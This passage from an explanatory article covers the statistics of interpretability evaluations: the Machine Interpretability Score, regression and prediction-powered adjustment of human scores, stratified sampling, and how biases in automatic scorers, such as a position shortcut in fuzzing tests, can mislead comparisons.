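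Adding neurons also cost money, because one of the five methods, MAIA, uses a commercial language model to investigate each neuron. Its explanations cost about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 ViT-B-16 neurons. For the same total spending on ResNet-50, including MAIA, the team could have tested about 170 neurons with 45 images each. The standard error would have been about 0.008, still below the published 0.010.

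The broader design would have made the scores of single neurons less accurate. With 45 images and two raters, each pair gets 90 ratings. In the revised test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 ratings pooled with SigLIP's probabilities, or 800 ratings without them. So 90 ratings would add little to an automatic score for a single neuron. They are more useful for an average over many neurons, because random rater mistakes partly cancel, while a systematic error in SigLIP would remain.

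The comparison between methods could also have been more precise without more judgements. All five methods explained the same neurons, but the revised paper uses a test for two independent samples. A paired test would compare two methods neuron by neuron, which removes the differences between neurons that affect both methods equally.

### An automatic score for the two-choice task

Brendel Group developed the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) to replace the raters in the two-choice task. A program sees the same reference and query images as a person would and compares them using DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to match human judgements. It works in three steps:

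1. For each query image, it calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones.
2. It subtracts the result for the weak query from the result for the strong query, which gives D.
3. It converts D into a probability of choosing correctly, 1/(1 + e^(−D/α)).

The MIS of a unit is the average of this probability over 20 image sets. The paper multiplies D by α = 0.16, but D must instead be divided by α. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so D can't exceed 4. Multiplying by 0.16 would therefore limit the score to 0.65, but the paper reports averages of 0.99 for the easiest units. With division, a D of 0.4 gives a probability of 92%.

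The researchers compared the MIS with the human scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected in 2023. Across units, the correlation was 0.80. They estimated that, with about 30 human responses per unit, noise would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of 0.82, so the MIS was close to the highest correlation these data allowed. Across the averages for 14 combinations of model and test setting, the correlation was 0.98. They fitted only one value, α, to human data, using 5% of the units.

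They also tested predictions for new units. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 people then judged them. The high group scored significantly better than randomly chosen units and the low group significantly worse.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They found that better image classifiers tend to have less interpretable units. The human study of nine models had found no clear relation, perhaps because it covered too few models.

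### Adjusting the human average

A team that has an automatic score for every unit and human scores for some can combine them. Suppose 84 tested units have an average human score of 0.78 and an average MIS of 0.81, while the average MIS of all the model's units is 0.84. The tested units were probably harder than average, so 0.78 is probably too low for the model. A regression estimator corrects for this:

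- adjusted score = h + b × (M − m)

Here h is the average human score of the tested units, m is their average automatic score, and M is the average automatic score of all units. The slope b, estimated from the tested units, is the expected change in the human score when the automatic score rises by one point. If b is 0.8, the adjusted score is 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.804.

Prediction-powered inference is a newer name for a closely related method that applies to many statistics besides averages. In its basic form, it adds the average difference between human and automatic scores to the automatic average for all units. This is the formula above with b = 1, and it gives 0.84 + (0.78 − 0.81) = 0.81.

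A slope of 1 can make the estimate less precise if the automatic score is on a different scale. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and automatic scores 24, with a correlation of 0.5. The differences between them would have three times the variance of the human scores alone. The best slope here is 0.5 × 12/24 = 0.25. It is therefore safer to estimate the slope, as refined versions of prediction-powered inference do.

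If r is the correlation between the automatic score and the units' true human scores, the automatic score predicts a share r² of the variance between units. Only the remainder contributes to the uncertainty:

- variance of the adjusted score = σ_u²(1 − r²)/n + σ_w²/(nk)

The table shows the standard error in percentage points for the running example, with 2,520 trials, an average score of 80% and a spread of 12 points between units.

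| Units | Trials per unit | No automatic score | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 252 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 840 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A good automatic score helps most when a study has few units, because it reduces the noise from differences between units, which is larger when there are fewer of them. With a correlation of 0.9, the 84-unit design becomes more precise than 252 units without an automatic score. A correlation of 0.5 helps much less, since it removes only a quarter of the variance between units. The score doesn't reduce noise within units or noise from differences between raters, so it helps little in the design with one trial per unit, where nearly all the noise is within units.

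An automatic score also changes the best split when adding a unit uses a lot of the budget. In the formula for the best number of trials per unit, σ_u²(1 − r²) replaces σ_u². For the synthetic images of the 2023 study, r = 0.9 raises the best number from about 5 trials per unit to about 12.

The MIS may have an r above 0.9, since dividing its measured correlation by the noise limit gives 0.80/0.82 = 0.98. But the 0.80 was measured on units pooled from several models, and differences between models may account for part of it. To adjust the score of a single model, a team should use the correlation among that model's units.

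In stratification, the team sorts all units by their automatic score before the human study begins, divides them into groups, and draws a fixed number from each. If each group's share of the sample matches its share of the model, the average needs no weighting. Suppose the automatic score divides the units into two halves with average human scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The gap between the halves accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.0144 between units. Taking 42 units from each half removes this part from the sampling error and lowers the standard error of the 84-unit design from 1.51 to 1.05 points.

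Regression can improve a study that is already finished, but it works best if the relation between the two scores is roughly a straight line. Stratification works with any relation, and it also lets a team draw extra units from the group with low automatic scores to study obscure units. Each unit from that group must then count for less in the model score.

### Why the automatic score still needs human labels

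Both methods remain valid even if the automatic score is poor, because the human labels determine the result and the automatic score only reduces the noise. Using the automatic score alone introduces all of its bias.

Automatic scores for language models show how such a bias can arise. In fuzzing, a language model reads an explanation of a feature and a text with some tokens (words or word parts) marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most texts that activated the feature were 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, while the marks in the other texts almost never included the middle token.

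A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked was 97.9% accurate, averaged over texts that did and didn't activate the feature. The language models that had read the explanations reached 83.8%. The stored runs did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating texts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0%. A second rule, which only counted the marks and didn't depend on this reconstruction, reached 96.9%.

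These results show that the test can be passed without understanding the feature, but not that the language models took the shortcut. For each of the two main models, only 16 stored texts had a middle mark that pointed to the wrong answer, and the models rarely followed it. Chen also found an automatic scorer that did use the explanations. On ordinary text without the position clue, its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33, compared with 0.01 when it received another feature's explanation. Chen recommends publishing every automatic score next to the best score that a rule can reach on the same texts without the explanation.

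If the automatic score's bias differs between models, it can reverse a comparison. Suppose the automatic scores average 0.85 over all of model A's units and 0.80 over all of model B's. In a random sample from each model, people score 2 points below the automatic score for A and 5 points above it for B. The corrected scores are 0.83 and 0.85, so B leads. With 84 units per model, 30 trials per unit and r = 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so B's lead is uncertain, but A's original 5-point lead came from the automatic score's bias. The team needs human labels for both models, because a correction measured on A would be wrong for B.

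The human labels must also come from a random sample of units, or from a sample with known weights. Checking only the easiest and hardest units can show that an automatic score separates the extremes, but it will overstate the correlation among ordinary units and can give the wrong correction for the average.

Human labels can't correct a bias that people share with the automatic score. The MIS uses the same weakly activating references as the raters in the two-choice task, so it can probably benefit from elimination as they do. Its agreement with human scores would then come partly from this shared shortcut. To measure how much, a team would need the control experiment with uninformative references, or a different task.
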